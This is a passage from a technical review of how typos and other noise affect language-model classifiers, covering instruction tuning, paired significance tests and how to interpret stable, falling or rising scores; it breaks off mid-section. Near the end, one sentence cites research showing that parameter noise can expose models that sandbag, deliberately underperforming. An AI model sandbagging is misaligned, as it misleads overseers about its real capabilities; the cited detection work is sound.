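A base model and its instruction-tuned version have the same size, tokenizer and pre-training data, so comparing them isolates the combined effect of everything the developer did after pre-training. That usually includes other kinds of training besides instruction tuning.

In the MulTypo experiments, instruction-tuned models scored higher than base models on clean text but often lost as many points to typos, or more. On school maths, for example, the tuned Gemma models fell from about 48% to 33% at a 40% typo rate. This suggests that the gains on clean text came with little extra protection against typos. It does not show that tuning made the models more fragile overall, because the same point loss from a higher score is a smaller relative loss.

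Ganesh and colleagues found that instruction tuning raised average zero-shot accuracy across eight datasets by 1 to 10 points in every comparable pair of base and tuned models. On the clean MASSIVE requests, however, the base model was more accurate in four of seven pairs. Qwen2.5 7B scored 69.4% before tuning and 62.4% after it, so although the tuned version lost little accuracy under typos, it started from a lower score.

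Instruction tuning also affects how far typos shift a model's next-token probabilities. With 10% of characters replaced, Tao and colleagues measured an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.27 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and 0.32 for the instruction-tuned version. For Llama 2 7B, tuning raised the divergence from 0.24 to 0.26. This may be because tuned models put more probability on a few tokens, so more probability moves when the most likely token changes.

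### Training data and tokenizers

Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found smaller average drops for mT5 than for two 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon and BLOOM. The largest mT5 model lost an average of 2.3 points across all tasks and languages, compared with 3.7 for Falcon and 4.3 for BLOOM. They think the main reason is that mT5 was trained on more text, and list 2,733 billion English tokens for mT5 and 112 billion for BLOOM.

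But the larger number is the size of mT5's English corpus, only part of which was used in training. Its developers trained it on roughly a trillion tokens, of which 5.67%, or about 57 billion, were English. That is half as many English tokens as BLOOM was trained on. The models also differ in architecture and tokenizer, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of data. BLOOM's high average loss comes mostly from a test of finding names in text, where it lost 8.3 points. On XNLI it lost 5.4, about as much as the mT5 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters.

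Comparing languages within one model keeps the architecture and size constant, but the results conflict. At a 10% typo rate, MulTypo's errors lowered Gemma's scores by 11.9% in Russian and 10.6% in Bengali, while Gemma's English score rose by 2%. With misspellings from Wikipedia, English usually had the largest drop on XNLI. Multilingual BERT lost 10.6 points in English and 3.0 in Hindi.

Differences in the noise may explain this, since a language can look fragile when its test text contains more typos or more harmful ones. The Wikipedia misspellings affected 14% of the English tokens in XNLI but only 9% of the Hindi ones, and about twice as many verbs in English as in Spanish, German or French. Some of the supposed misspellings are real words, as in a French example where "veux" ("I want") became "veut" ("he wants").

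To isolate one property of the training data, Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned BLOOM to find names in either clean or misspelled text. The scores below combine missed and falsely identified names:

| Language | Test text | Trained on clean text | Trained on misspelled text |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | clean | 45.7 | 43.5 |
| | misspelled | 39.6 | 40.1 |
| Spanish | clean | 66.4 | 64.4 |
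| | misspelled | 56.8 | 59.5 |
| French | clean | 62.2 | 60.0 |
| | misspelled | 53.1 | 54.7 |

The gap between scores on clean and misspelled English text shrank from 6.1 points to 3.4. Most of this apparent gain in robustness came from a lower score on clean text, since the score on misspelled text rose by only half a point. In Spanish, more than half of the gain came from a higher score on misspelled text.

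The best evidence that tokenizers affect robustness is still the experiment by Altıntaş and colleagues, in which changing only the tokenizer changed how much accuracy the models lost to noise. But accuracy loss varied much more among the three related 7B models in the MASSIVE test, even though their tokenizers differed little.

### Closed models

FLUKE also covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GPT-5 (2025), whose developers do not disclose their sizes, and two open models, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1. Otmakhova and colleagues gave these models three classification tasks without examples: judging the sentiment of film reviews, deciding which of two people a pronoun referred to, and saying whether the last line of a dialogue contradicted an earlier one.

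The table shows the share of texts for which a change made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. The last three columns are averages over 17 kinds of change.

| Model | Sentiment, spelling | Sentiment, negation | Sentiment, average | Pronouns, average | Contradictions, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 8.3% |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 17.7% | 8.0% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
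| Llama 3.1 405B | 3% | 15.6% | 4.8% | 10.7% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 16.7% | 3.6% | 7.7% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 17.7% | 4.4% | 10.5% | 8.2% |

GPT-5 was the most stable model on sentiment and pronouns but the least stable on average on contradictions, where GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 were almost as unstable. Claude 3.5 was the least stable on sentiment and the second most stable on the other two tasks. A model's robustness ranking on one task may therefore be a poor predictor of its ranking on another.

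Three of the models gave the same sentiment answers when a word was misspelled, but with about 100 reviews, the true rate of changed answers could still be as high as about 3%. Adding a word or phrase that expresses an opinion had a much larger effect, changing whether the answer was correct in 10% to 16% of cases.

Otmakhova and colleagues also told GPT-5 in the prompt which kind of change they had made, but this did not consistently improve its results, much like the warnings about typos in the Korean exam questions. GPT-5's average on sentiment was 0.2 points higher with the warning.

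### Similar output shifts, different accuracy drops

Tao and colleagues found similar curves for next-token probabilities, but on MASSIVE, typos lowered one 7B model's score by 0.8 points and another's by 13.4. The two measurements can differ even if both are correct.

Suppose two models classify the same 100 positive reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the only possible next tokens. Typos lower the probability of "positive" by the same amount for every review:

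| Model | "Positive", clean | "Positive", typos | JS divergence | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.063 | 100% | 100% |
| B | 0.68 | 0.33 | 0.063 | 100% | 0% |

The same output shift changes all of model B's labels and none of model A's, because model B started with narrower margins. Real models have both wide and narrow margins, so the contrast will be less extreme, but a few more narrow margins are enough to give one model a larger accuracy drop than another.

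The confidence scores that Ganesh and colleagues collected are weak evidence that margins did differ. They compared the probability each model assigned to its answers with how often answers given that probability were right. For Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the average gap was 33.5 points. Overconfidence could account for at most 28.2 of these, because the model was 71.8% accurate and confidence can't exceed 100%. The model must therefore have been underconfident about some answers, as expected if many had close rivals. The gap for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was only 6.6 points. However, these scores are a rough substitute for margins, and the DeepSeek model, which lost the most, had a gap of 15.9 points, less than half that of Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

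The two studies also measured different outputs. Tao and colleagues recorded next-token probabilities after ordinary sentences, with no instruction or list of labels. A typo can greatly change which word is likely to come next without affecting the choice between "set alarm" and "play music". If it damages the one word in a seven-word request that identifies the intent, it can also change the chosen label without much effect on the next-word probabilities.

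A model can rank very differently on the two measures. The next-token probabilities of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct shifted more under character noise than those of 13 of the other 17 models, yet the model had the smallest typo loss of the 28 in the MASSIVE test. Tao and colleagues say that their curves give no guarantee about the accuracy of a model's top answer. To choose a classifier for misspelled text, one has to measure its accuracy on such text, with the labels and prompt it will use.

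## Measuring a drop in accuracy

Suppose someone tests a classifier on 500 texts and then on the same texts with typos. It labels 358 of the clean texts correctly (71.6%) and 343 of the misspelled ones (68.6%), so accuracy falls by 3.0 percentage points. Another 500 texts, or other typos in the same texts, would have given a different figure, so part or all of the drop could be due to chance.

### Pairing the answers

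To estimate the role of chance, one needs to know how many individual answers changed:

| | Right with typos | Wrong with typos |
|---|---|---|
| Right on clean text | 318 | 40 |
| Wrong on clean text | 25 | 117 |

The typos turned 40 right answers wrong and 25 wrong answers right. The other 435 texts had the same result both times and contribute nothing to the drop. With *b* = 40, *c* = 25 and *N* = 500:

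```
drop           = (b − c) / N                     = 3.0 points
standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N       = 1.6 points
95% interval   = drop ± 1.96 · standard error    = −0.1 to 6.1 points
```

The interval just includes zero, so the typos may do no harm on average. It also includes a drop of 6 points, so this result is not evidence of robustness either.

Both accuracies are measured on the same texts, so the results are paired, but they are often treated as if they came from different texts. At about 70% accuracy, each has a standard error of 2.0 points, which gives 2.9 points for the difference if the pairing is ignored. That is too large because it allows for one set of texts being easier than the other. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compare language models with compressed versions of themselves and estimate that ignoring the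 pairing typically overstates the error by a factor of about 2.2.

Pairing also reduces the number of texts an experiment needs. A formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number required to detect a real drop in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% significance level:

```
texts needed ≈ 7.85 · (share of results that change) / (drop)²
             = 7.85 · 0.13 / 0.03²  ≈  1,130
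```

With 500 texts, an experimenter would detect a real 3-point drop less than half the time. If the two conditions used different texts, the experimenter would need about 3,700 texts per condition.

Some experimenters, including Tsuji and colleagues, test only texts that the model classified correctly in clean form. This makes it easier to study how errors arise, but it exaggerates the drop, because answers can then only get worse. In the example, the model misclassifies 40 of these 358 texts once typos are added, an apparent drop of 11 points. The test leaves out the 25 texts that the model classifies correctly only with typos, which would partly offset the drop.

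### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the results that changed. If typos made no difference to accuracy, each of the 65 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 40 to 25 is 8.2%, so the result is not significant at the 5% level. A quicker version compares the following number with 3.84:

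```
(b − c)² / (b + c) = 15² / 65 = 3.46
```

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing model scores, uses the exact coin-toss calculation when fewer than 25 results changed. Otherwise, it uses the approximation with a small correction.

Kübler and colleagues count only splits in the harmful direction, because they are testing whether a model got worse. This halves the probability to 4.1%, which makes the same drop significant. Either version is legitimate, but the experimenter has to choose one before seeing the results.

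Results can change without accuracy falling, so the number of changed results doesn't measure harm. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B twice on about 25,000 benchmark questions with identical settings and no deliberate randomness. Tiny rounding differences still changed 1.3% of the results, but accuracy moved by only 0.02 points. One compressed version of the model changed 8.7% of the results without a detectable loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, far more than chance would explain. It is therefore useful to run the clean texts twice to see how many answers change without any perturbation.

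Testing many perturbations produces false alarms. If 20 harmless perturbations each get an independent test at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Holm's method corrects for this by sorting the *p*-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Suppose five typo rates give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.200. Four are below 0.05, but only the first two remain significant after the correction, because 0.020 is above 0.05/3. An alternative is a single test of whether accuracy falls as the typo rate rises.

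The same problem affects rankings of models. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU. After correction for comparing all 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas could not run a paired test, which might have confirmed more of the gaps, because the models' answers to individual questions were not public.

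### Several draws of the noise

A typo in "incredible" does more harm than one in "movie", so whether the model misclassifies a text depends partly on which letters the program happens to change. The program's random seed determines this. Running it with several seeds and averaging the results for each text reduces the effect of luck:

```
variance of the average drop = (variance between texts + variance between draws / S) / N
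```

Here *S* is the number of draws per text. Suppose half the variance in the example comes from differences between texts and half from the draws. Ten draws per text would then lower the standard error from 1.6 to 1.2 points. Even unlimited draws would leave it at about 1.1, so lowering it further would require more texts.

Ten draws for each of the 500 texts produce 5,000 results, but these are not independent. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.5 points, which is much too small. Averaging the draws for each text first, then calculating the standard error from the 500 averages, corrects this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats paraphrases of the same question similarly, resampling whole questions rather than single paraphrases.

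Reporting only the spread between seeds is also misleading, because every seed uses the same texts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that this spread leaves out the random variation from the choice of texts. With few runs, the spread is also a poor estimate of the variation from the draws. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, an estimate of that variation based on the five overall scores had about 500 times the variance of one based on the individual answers.

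The formula above applies only if the random choices are made separately for each text. If an experimenter adds the same random vector to the activations for every text, the choice of vector affects all the results, just as an altered instruction would. Testing more texts doesn't reduce the resulting error, so the experimenter needs to test many different vectors.

The number of draws needed depends on the measure. Tao and colleagues used a single seed for most of their curves, each an average over at least 1,000 inputs, because a new seed changed the averages by less than 0.3%. They used ten seeds at each noise level for the more delicate comparison of models before and after training. Accuracy probably needs more draws than these averages of continuous measures, because a tiny shift in a text's margin can change its result from right to wrong.

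### How the measure can reverse a ranking

Suppose two models classify texts into four equally frequent labels, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The last column shows *R*, the share of above-chance accuracy that remains after the input is perturbed. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used this measure for missing words.

| Model | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points | Relative drop | Above-chance accuracy kept |
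|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 75% | 15 | 17% | 77% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 10 | 20% | 60% |

```
A: (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.90 − 0.25) = 0.77
B: (0.40 − 0.25) / (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.60
```

Model B loses fewer points than Model A, but it loses 10 of the 25 points by which it beat guessing, while A loses 15 of 65. The drop in points is the right measure for predicting extra errors, which would be 150 per 1,000 texts for A and 100 for B. The share of its lead over guessing that each model keeps is better for comparing how well their ability to classify withstands the perturbation. For choosing between the models, accuracy on the perturbed texts matters most, and A's is much higher.

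The relative drop in accuracy ignores chance, so it can rank models differently from the share of above-chance accuracy they keep. On a two-label task, where chance is 50%, a model that falls from 60% to 54% has a relative drop of 10% but keeps only 40% of its above-chance accuracy. A model that falls from 90% to 78% has a larger relative drop, 13%, but keeps 70% of its above-chance accuracy.

Correcting for chance makes the result less stable when clean accuracy is low. A 2-point error in perturbed accuracy changes the share kept by 3 points for A and 8 points for B. For a model with a clean accuracy of 27%, the same error would change the share kept by 100 points, making the measure useless.

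It also depends on using the right chance level. If 40% of the texts had the same label, B would no longer do better than always choosing that label.

Comparing two drops requires more data than measuring one. If two models' drops each have a standard error of 1.6 points and their errors are independent, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.3 points, so drops of 3 and 6 points would not be clearly different. Testing both models on the same perturbed texts can reduce this error if the models tend to fail on the same ones.

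### Preprocessing and strength

A program that adds typos often changes the text in other ways. It might split the text into words and rejoin them with single spaces, which removes line breaks, or convert everything to lowercase. The clean text should go through the same program with the typo rate set to zero. If accuracy is 80% on the original texts, 78% after this step and 74% with typos, the typos account for only 4 of the 6 points lost.

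The same check works for dropout or noise added inside the model. The experimenter runs the code that adds it with the strength set to zero and confirms that the answers match those of the unmodified model. This check could have revealed why ALBERT's accuracy varied between runs in Caiado and Hahsler's experiment even when dropout was supposedly off.

Different types of perturbation must also be compared at similar strengths. Replacing 10% of characters affects far more words than deleting 10% of words. A replacement rate of 2.1% would damage about 10% of five-letter words. Even then, the two perturbations would not be fully equivalent, because a misspelled word may still be recognisable. For dropout and Gaussian noise, one can match the size of the disturbance relative to the activations.

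The nominal rate can also be misleading for short texts. If a program deletes each word in a set of seven-word requests with probability 0.1, it leaves 48% of the requests unchanged. An average drop of 3 points then means a drop of almost 6 points among the requests that lost at least one word. Reporting the share of texts that changed lets readers calculate this larger drop.

### Missing answers and shifts between labels

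With free generation, it helps to count missing labels separately from wrong ones. Suppose these are the results for 500 texts:

| | Right label | Wrong label | No usable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 350 | 140 | 10 |
| Perturbed | 325 | 130 | 45 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 65% when typos are added. But among the answers with a usable label, 71.4% are right in both conditions, so the model gave fewer usable labels on the texts with typos. It may have started commenting on the typos or asking what the writer meant. A stricter output format might fix this, but it would not help a model that misunderstood the texts. Accuracy among usable answers isn't enough on its own, because a model may fail to give a label mainly on difficult texts, which would raise this figure.

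The small DeepSeek model ran out of tokens before it could label any voice-assistant requests, so it scored zero. Typos could not have lowered that score, and a drop of 0.0 points would have made the model look perfectly robust. A larger DeepSeek model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 68.6% with the same 20-token limit. Ganesh and colleagues did not report how many answers were unusable for each model, so it is unclear how much missing labels contributed to the other models' drops in accuracy under typos.

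Faults in the software can have similar effects. Kübler and colleagues left a set of maths problems out of their tests of Llama 3.3 70B because a mismatch in how the program read the answers gave even the uncompressed model a score close to zero. Some experimenters use a second language model to find the label in a long answer, but that model also makes errors. In two applications where language models judged texts, Messing found that ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for such errors.

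Overall accuracy can also hide a shift in a model's predictions from one label to another. Suppose a model classifies 80% of positive reviews and 80% of negative reviews correctly. With typos, it gets 96% of the positive and 58% of the negative ones right. If the two kinds are equally frequent, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points, to 77%, although the model misclassifies more than twice as many negative reviews. Reporting the change in accuracy for each label reveals this shift.

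With many labels, the accuracy measured for each one becomes unreliable. In a test of 500 requests with 60 intents, an average label has about eight texts, and the standard error of its accuracy is around 16 points. Reporting how often the model chose each label before and after the perturbation is then more informative.

### Current guidance

Before calculating an error, one has to decide what the result should apply to. The statistical framework in *New Report* (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, February 2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on similar questions in general. For the 500 texts and their particular typos, the drop is exactly 3.0 points, apart from any randomness in the model. A claim about other texts of the same kind requires the standard error of 1.6.

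NIST also recommends considering mixed models, which jointly estimate each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) shows that a mixed model gives the same result as the paired method for two language models and extends that method to more than two. With six language models and 1,497 exam questions, claims about which was better held up only when the analysis both paired the answers and corrected for multiple comparisons.

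The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) advises evaluators to report standard errors or intervals, run each item several times, and use a power calculation to choose the number of items. It also recommends reading some of the outputs to find formatting errors and refusals that an average score would hide.

The network also warns against choosing prompts or settings on the same items used for the final results. In a robustness test, this can exaggerate the drop. If an experimenter tries many prompts and keeps the one with the highest clean accuracy, part of its lead is luck on those particular texts, and some of that advantage may disappear when typos change the texts.

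Miller suggests reporting a comparison of two models with the number of questions, the paired difference with its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the two models' scores. The same format suits a comparison of clean and perturbed texts. If the report also includes the two counts of changed results, 40 and 25 in the typo example, readers can repeat McNemar's test.

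## What a stable, falling or rising score shows

A significance test can show that typos lowered a classifier's accuracy, but not why. Several causes can produce the same change, and some have little to do with robustness.

### Stable scores

Suppose a classifier gets 80% of film reviews right, and still gets 80% right after a program deletes a third of the words. There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different check:

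| Possible reason | Check |
|---|---|
| The model works out the label from the damaged text | See whether people can do so too |
| It relies on a cue peculiar to the dataset | Hide the part of the text that should decide the answer |
| It remembers the reviews from training | Test it on texts written after its training |
| It ignores the text, and 80% of the reviews happen to be positive | Count how often it gives each label |

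Models sometimes recover the intended text from noisy input. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B rewrote corrupted maths problems in clean form as part of its answers. When a model returns only a class label, the output doesn't show whether it recovered the text.

The evidence for dataset cues comes mostly from natural language inference. In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and then removed every noun from the test pairs. Accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. One pair was left with the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a", and BERT still correctly answered "contradiction". That answer is arguably sound, since "not all" conflicts with "every single", but a correct answer is harder to defend when the premise is missing altogether.

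Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used this idea to test current models. They trained a simple classifier on only the words and word pairs in the hypotheses. It got 54.3% of MNLI right, compared with 33.3% by chance. They called the items it got right "easy" and the others "hard". OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones when they removed the nouns, and 18.1 points less when they removed the premises. When they kept only nouns and verbs, the model lost more on the easy items, as one would expect if it relied on words like "not" and "never".

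Qwen3.8-27B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same pattern, but other models did not. GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items when the nouns were missing. The cues may still matter for GPT-4o, because it showed the expected pattern on newly written items in MNLI's style, but the results on MNLI itself don't establish this.

A cue that survives perturbation can also be useful outside the dataset. In *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022), RoBERTa correctly classified 761 sentences with their nouns removed. A list of words with known sentiment was enough to label 383 of them correctly. Someone who writes "wonderful" in a review usually means it, so a model that uses this word will also do well on other reviews.

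Stability can be a fault, because some edits should change the answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) showed this with image classifiers trained to resist small changes. The test images were altered so that people saw a different object, such as a 5 instead of a 3. One of these classifiers agreed with people on 60% of the images altered by a program and 12% of those altered by hand. A test of a text classifier should therefore include edits that reverse the correct label, like those that Chakraborty and colleagues used to rank prompts.

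### A slope test for model judges

Khomiakov and Frellsen treat a stable score as a warning sign. Their test is for people who want a language model to judge or label data and have few correct labels to check it against. They add increasing amounts of noise to the input and fit a straight line to the results:

```
accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · noise level + random error
```

If β₁ is significantly below zero in a one-sided test at the 5% level, they call the dataset "sensitive". Otherwise they call it "insensitive" and advise against trusting the model on that task.

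The four text datasets used to test GPT-5-mini were all sensitive. Each prompt had 20 worked examples, and each noise level had five runs. The noise level for text runs from 0 to 1, so a slope of −0.42 means the fitted line falls 42 points across that range.

| Dataset | Slope |
|---|---|
| SST-2 (short film-review sentences, two labels) | −0.42 |
| Yelp (reviews, five labels) | −0.41 |
| Financial PhraseBank (sentences from financial news) | −0.37 |
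| IMDB (full film reviews, two labels) | −0.21 |

A likely reason accuracy fell least on IMDB is that its reviews are much longer, so more of the words that express an opinion are left intact. The chance level of 50% can't explain the smaller drop, because it is the same on SST-2, where accuracy fell twice as steeply.

The other datasets were tables of numbers, such as flower measurements or patients' test results, from which the model had to predict a category. Khomiakov and Frellsen added Gaussian noise in proportion to each column's spread. Accuracy fell significantly on only 49 of 138 classification datasets, and performance fell on 5 of 21 tasks where the model had to predict a number. Khomiakov and Frellsen think the model relied on artefacts of the dataset or memorised associations in many of the remaining tasks.

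A robust model would also be insensitive to noise. If robustness explained the insensitivity, one would expect the model to do well on the insensitive datasets, so they measured its accuracy without noise on new rows from 124 of the classification datasets. Median accuracy was 61.8% on the 83 insensitive datasets and 69.1% on the 41 sensitive ones. The difference is in the direction they predicted, but its 95% interval runs from −3.6 to 18.6 points, so the comparison doesn't settle the question.

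A real difference in clean accuracy would also have a simpler explanation than memorisation, because noise cannot lower accuracy much when it is already near chance. Ganesh and colleagues set aside their weakest models for this reason when they discussed robustness. The medians don't correct for chance either, and 62% accuracy is poor with two labels but good with ten. Datasets with two labels were sensitive in 30% of cases, compared with 55% for datasets with six to ten labels.

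The prompts may have caused some of the insensitivity, because each showed at most ten columns of the table. Of the 48 datasets with ten columns or fewer, 23 were sensitive, but only 1 of the 17 with more than 50 columns was. As Khomiakov and Frellsen mention, the model may have had little useful information even without noise when most of the columns were hidden. For three datasets, the slope was zero to four decimal places and the *p*-value exactly 0.5 under both kinds of noise, as if accuracy had never changed. A model that gives every row the same label would produce this result.

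The count of 49 is also approximate. A dataset could qualify under either kind of noise, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 10% instead of 5%. Some published labels don't match their *p*-values. A dataset on spinal disorders is labeled insensitive despite a *p*-value of 0.008 for one kind of noise, and a number-prediction dataset on superconductors is labeled sensitive despite a *p*-value of 0.20 for both.

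A stable score under perturbation is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy on the same dataset, unperturbed. If that accuracy is near chance, the model is already unsuitable, whether or not its score is stable. If it is well above chance, the model may be robust or may rely on a shortcut, and a stable score is consistent with both.

A straight-line fit can also miss a real effect. With accuracies of 80%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 80% at five evenly spaced noise levels, the slope is zero, although the noise lowers accuracy by up to 30 points. Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found curves of roughly this shape in *The Text Uncanny Valley*. They inserted spaces inside words and asked models to find lines missing from a copy of a document. The scores of Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku fell, then partly recovered as the text approached fully separated letters.

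Tong and colleagues think models can process whole words or single letters but struggle with an irregular mixture of the two. The dip was much smaller on legal and mathematical texts when extra spaces could come only after the first letter of a word, which supports this explanation. Their task requires matching lines exactly, so a classifier may not show such a dip. Comparing the score at each noise level with the clean score, as well as fitting a line, would reveal a dip if it occurs.

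### Falling scores

A falling score can mean that the model is fragile or that the perturbation destroyed the evidence for the label. For example, a negative review that loses its "not" may become positive. A model that then answers "positive" is marked wrong, even though it classified the perturbed text correctly.

People's accuracy on the same texts helps to separate the two causes. Suppose a model falls from 90% to 70%, and consider two possible results for human readers:

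| | Clean | Perturbed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 90% | 70% | 20 |
| Readers, first case | 95% | 94% | 1 |
| Readers, second case | 95% | 74% | 21 |

In the first case, the evidence is still there and the model fails to use it. In the second, lost evidence could explain the whole drop, but the model and the readers may fail on different texts, so it is better to compare them text by text. Human accuracy isn't an upper limit, because a model may use cues that people overlook, as the results on noun-free sentence pairs suggest.

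*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, the adversarial word-replacement tool that Agrawal and colleagues later applied to instructions. Human raters gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of film reviews and 85% of sentence pairs, in samples of 100 each. Most of the errors TextFooler caused were therefore genuine model failures.

In *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts, five people rated each of 5,581 texts. They still recognised the original label in about 81% of the texts from abuse datasets, but in only 48% to 52% of those from sentiment datasets. About half of the apparent failures on sentiment may therefore reflect a change in the text's meaning. This share is somewhat too high, because a neutral median rating counted as a lost label. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021),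 people edited the texts themselves and fooled the classifier about half the time, but other readers still saw the intended sentiment in only 58% of those successful edits.

The effect of shortening a text depends on which part the experimenter removes. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) examined the common practice of cutting the middle out of a long prompt to see how models cope with less context. Most of the fall in scores came from removing the passage that contained the answer. Removing only irrelevant passages helped on three benchmarks. On a fourth, where every item in the prompt contributed to the answer, the two ways of cutting gave statistically indistinguishable results. A similar control for a classifier of customers' messages would compare removing a passage that contains the customer's request with removing an equally long passage that doesn't.

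A score can also fall partly because the model shifts towards one label. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MNLI, GPT-4o's most frequent answer went from 38% to 65% of items, and accuracy fell by 28.2 points. Correcting for this shift, as with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reduced the drop to 20.9 points. The shift therefore caused about a quarter of the drop, and a user could correct for it without repairing the texts.

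### Rising scores

Small rises are often due to chance or to a poorly matched baseline. When Talman and colleagues removed all conjunctions from the third part of ANLI, RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 44.4% to 46.5%. They suggest that shorter texts make the essential information easier to find. But the rise amounts to 25 of 1,200 items, and the clean score came from another team's published results. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis later tried to reproduce these scores, their results differed by up to three points. Accuracy rose in 9 of the 24 comparisons, nearly always by less than one point, which could happen if the baseline were slightly too low.

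A perturbation can also raise accuracy by cancelling an existing preference for one label. In the earlier example of a model that favours "positive", the sum of preference and evidence for a mildly negative review was +0.39, which gave the wrong label. If typos lower the score of "positive" by 1 on every text, the sum becomes −0.61 and the model gives the right label, although it is no better at distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones. *Beyond Performance* (2024) found substantial label bias of this kind in ten language models across 279 classification tasks, even after calibration.

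Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, explain how random changes can have such a systematic effect. They define the shift for a text as

```
shift = average score over perturbed versions − score of the clean text
```

As with dropout, a perturbation that averages to zero can still shift the average output. They then prove a limit on how far any of *m* texts' scores will move. With probability at least 1 − φ, no score changes by more than

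```
C + √(V · m / φ)
```

where *C* is the largest shift in either direction and *V* the largest variance of the change. Making the model's response less variable shrinks the second term but leaves *C* as it is. The limit is very loose, however. For 100 texts, φ = 0.05 and a standard deviation of only 0.1, the second term is already 4.5.

Zhou and colleagues tested three base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with altered formatting, typos or invisible characters. These changes shifted the labels' scores, which lowered accuracy on some classification tasks and raised it on others. Subtracting a constant from a label's score can undo a harmful shift that is similar for most texts, but not one that moves the score in opposite directions for different texts. Their main experiments covered only tasks on which the perturbations had lowered performance by more than 1%, so they don't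 show how common gains are.

Finally, a perturbation can remove something that was holding performance down. Tong and colleagues found that a few extra spaces improved scores on program code, probably because the spaces broke up long names like "getUserByEmailAndPassword". *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) found that adding noise to a model's parameters can raise its scores if it had been underperforming on purpose.

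### Noise that makes text look biased

Some classifiers measure a quantity, such as the share of biased posts on a website, and noise can change the result even if the meaning of the posts stays the same. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* tested this with 3,822 chatbot responses to questions that invite a stereotype. In one question, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the chatbot is asked who lacked stamina. Four models judged whether each response favoured the first person, the second person or neither. The experimenters counted a response as biased if the model chose either person.

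They then added typos to about 30% of the words and compared each model's judgments of the altered text with its judgments of the clean text. The percentages in brackets, calculated from the published figures, are the share of responses that changed in that direction, out of those that could have.

| Judge | Neutral became biased | Biased became neutral | Rise in share judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|
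| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 (11.4%) | 2 (0.1%) | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 (5.2%) | 20 (1.2%) | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 (1.4%) | 9 (0.5%) | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 (1.6%) | 24 (1.3%) | 0.2 points |

Almost all of Llama's changes were toward judging posts as biased. If the typos had only made its judgments less reliable, changes in both directions would be expected. Someone using Llama to compare two websites could wrongly conclude that the one with more typos has more biased posts. For GPT-5.4, the difference between the two directions was no larger than chance could produce.

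The result for Llama doesn't depend on a few particular typos or questions. With a mixture of typos, informal spelling and missing punctuation, each of four random seeds produced 253 to 288 changes towards bias and 0 to 4 away from it. The responses came from only 42 distinct questions, but for 41 of them changes towards bias were more common than changes away from it.

The experimenters suggest that a model has to consider the whole response to call it neutral, while a single legible fragment can be enough to pick a person. A general shift away from the label "neither" would produce the same pattern. Comparing label scores, as Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did, could test this, but the experimenters recorded only the generated labels. They also note that a model might simply match a misspelled name to one of the two options.

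The study measures changes in judgment, not errors. It does not test whether the original judgments were right, whether people would judge the misspelled responses the same way, or whether the chosen person matched the stereotype.

### Gaussian noise as an artefact

Researchers also use Gaussian noise to find out which parts of a model carry a piece of information. In activation patching, which Busigin and Pinter also used on split words, they copy one activation at a time from a run on the intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one:

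```
recovery = 100 × (restored − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)
```

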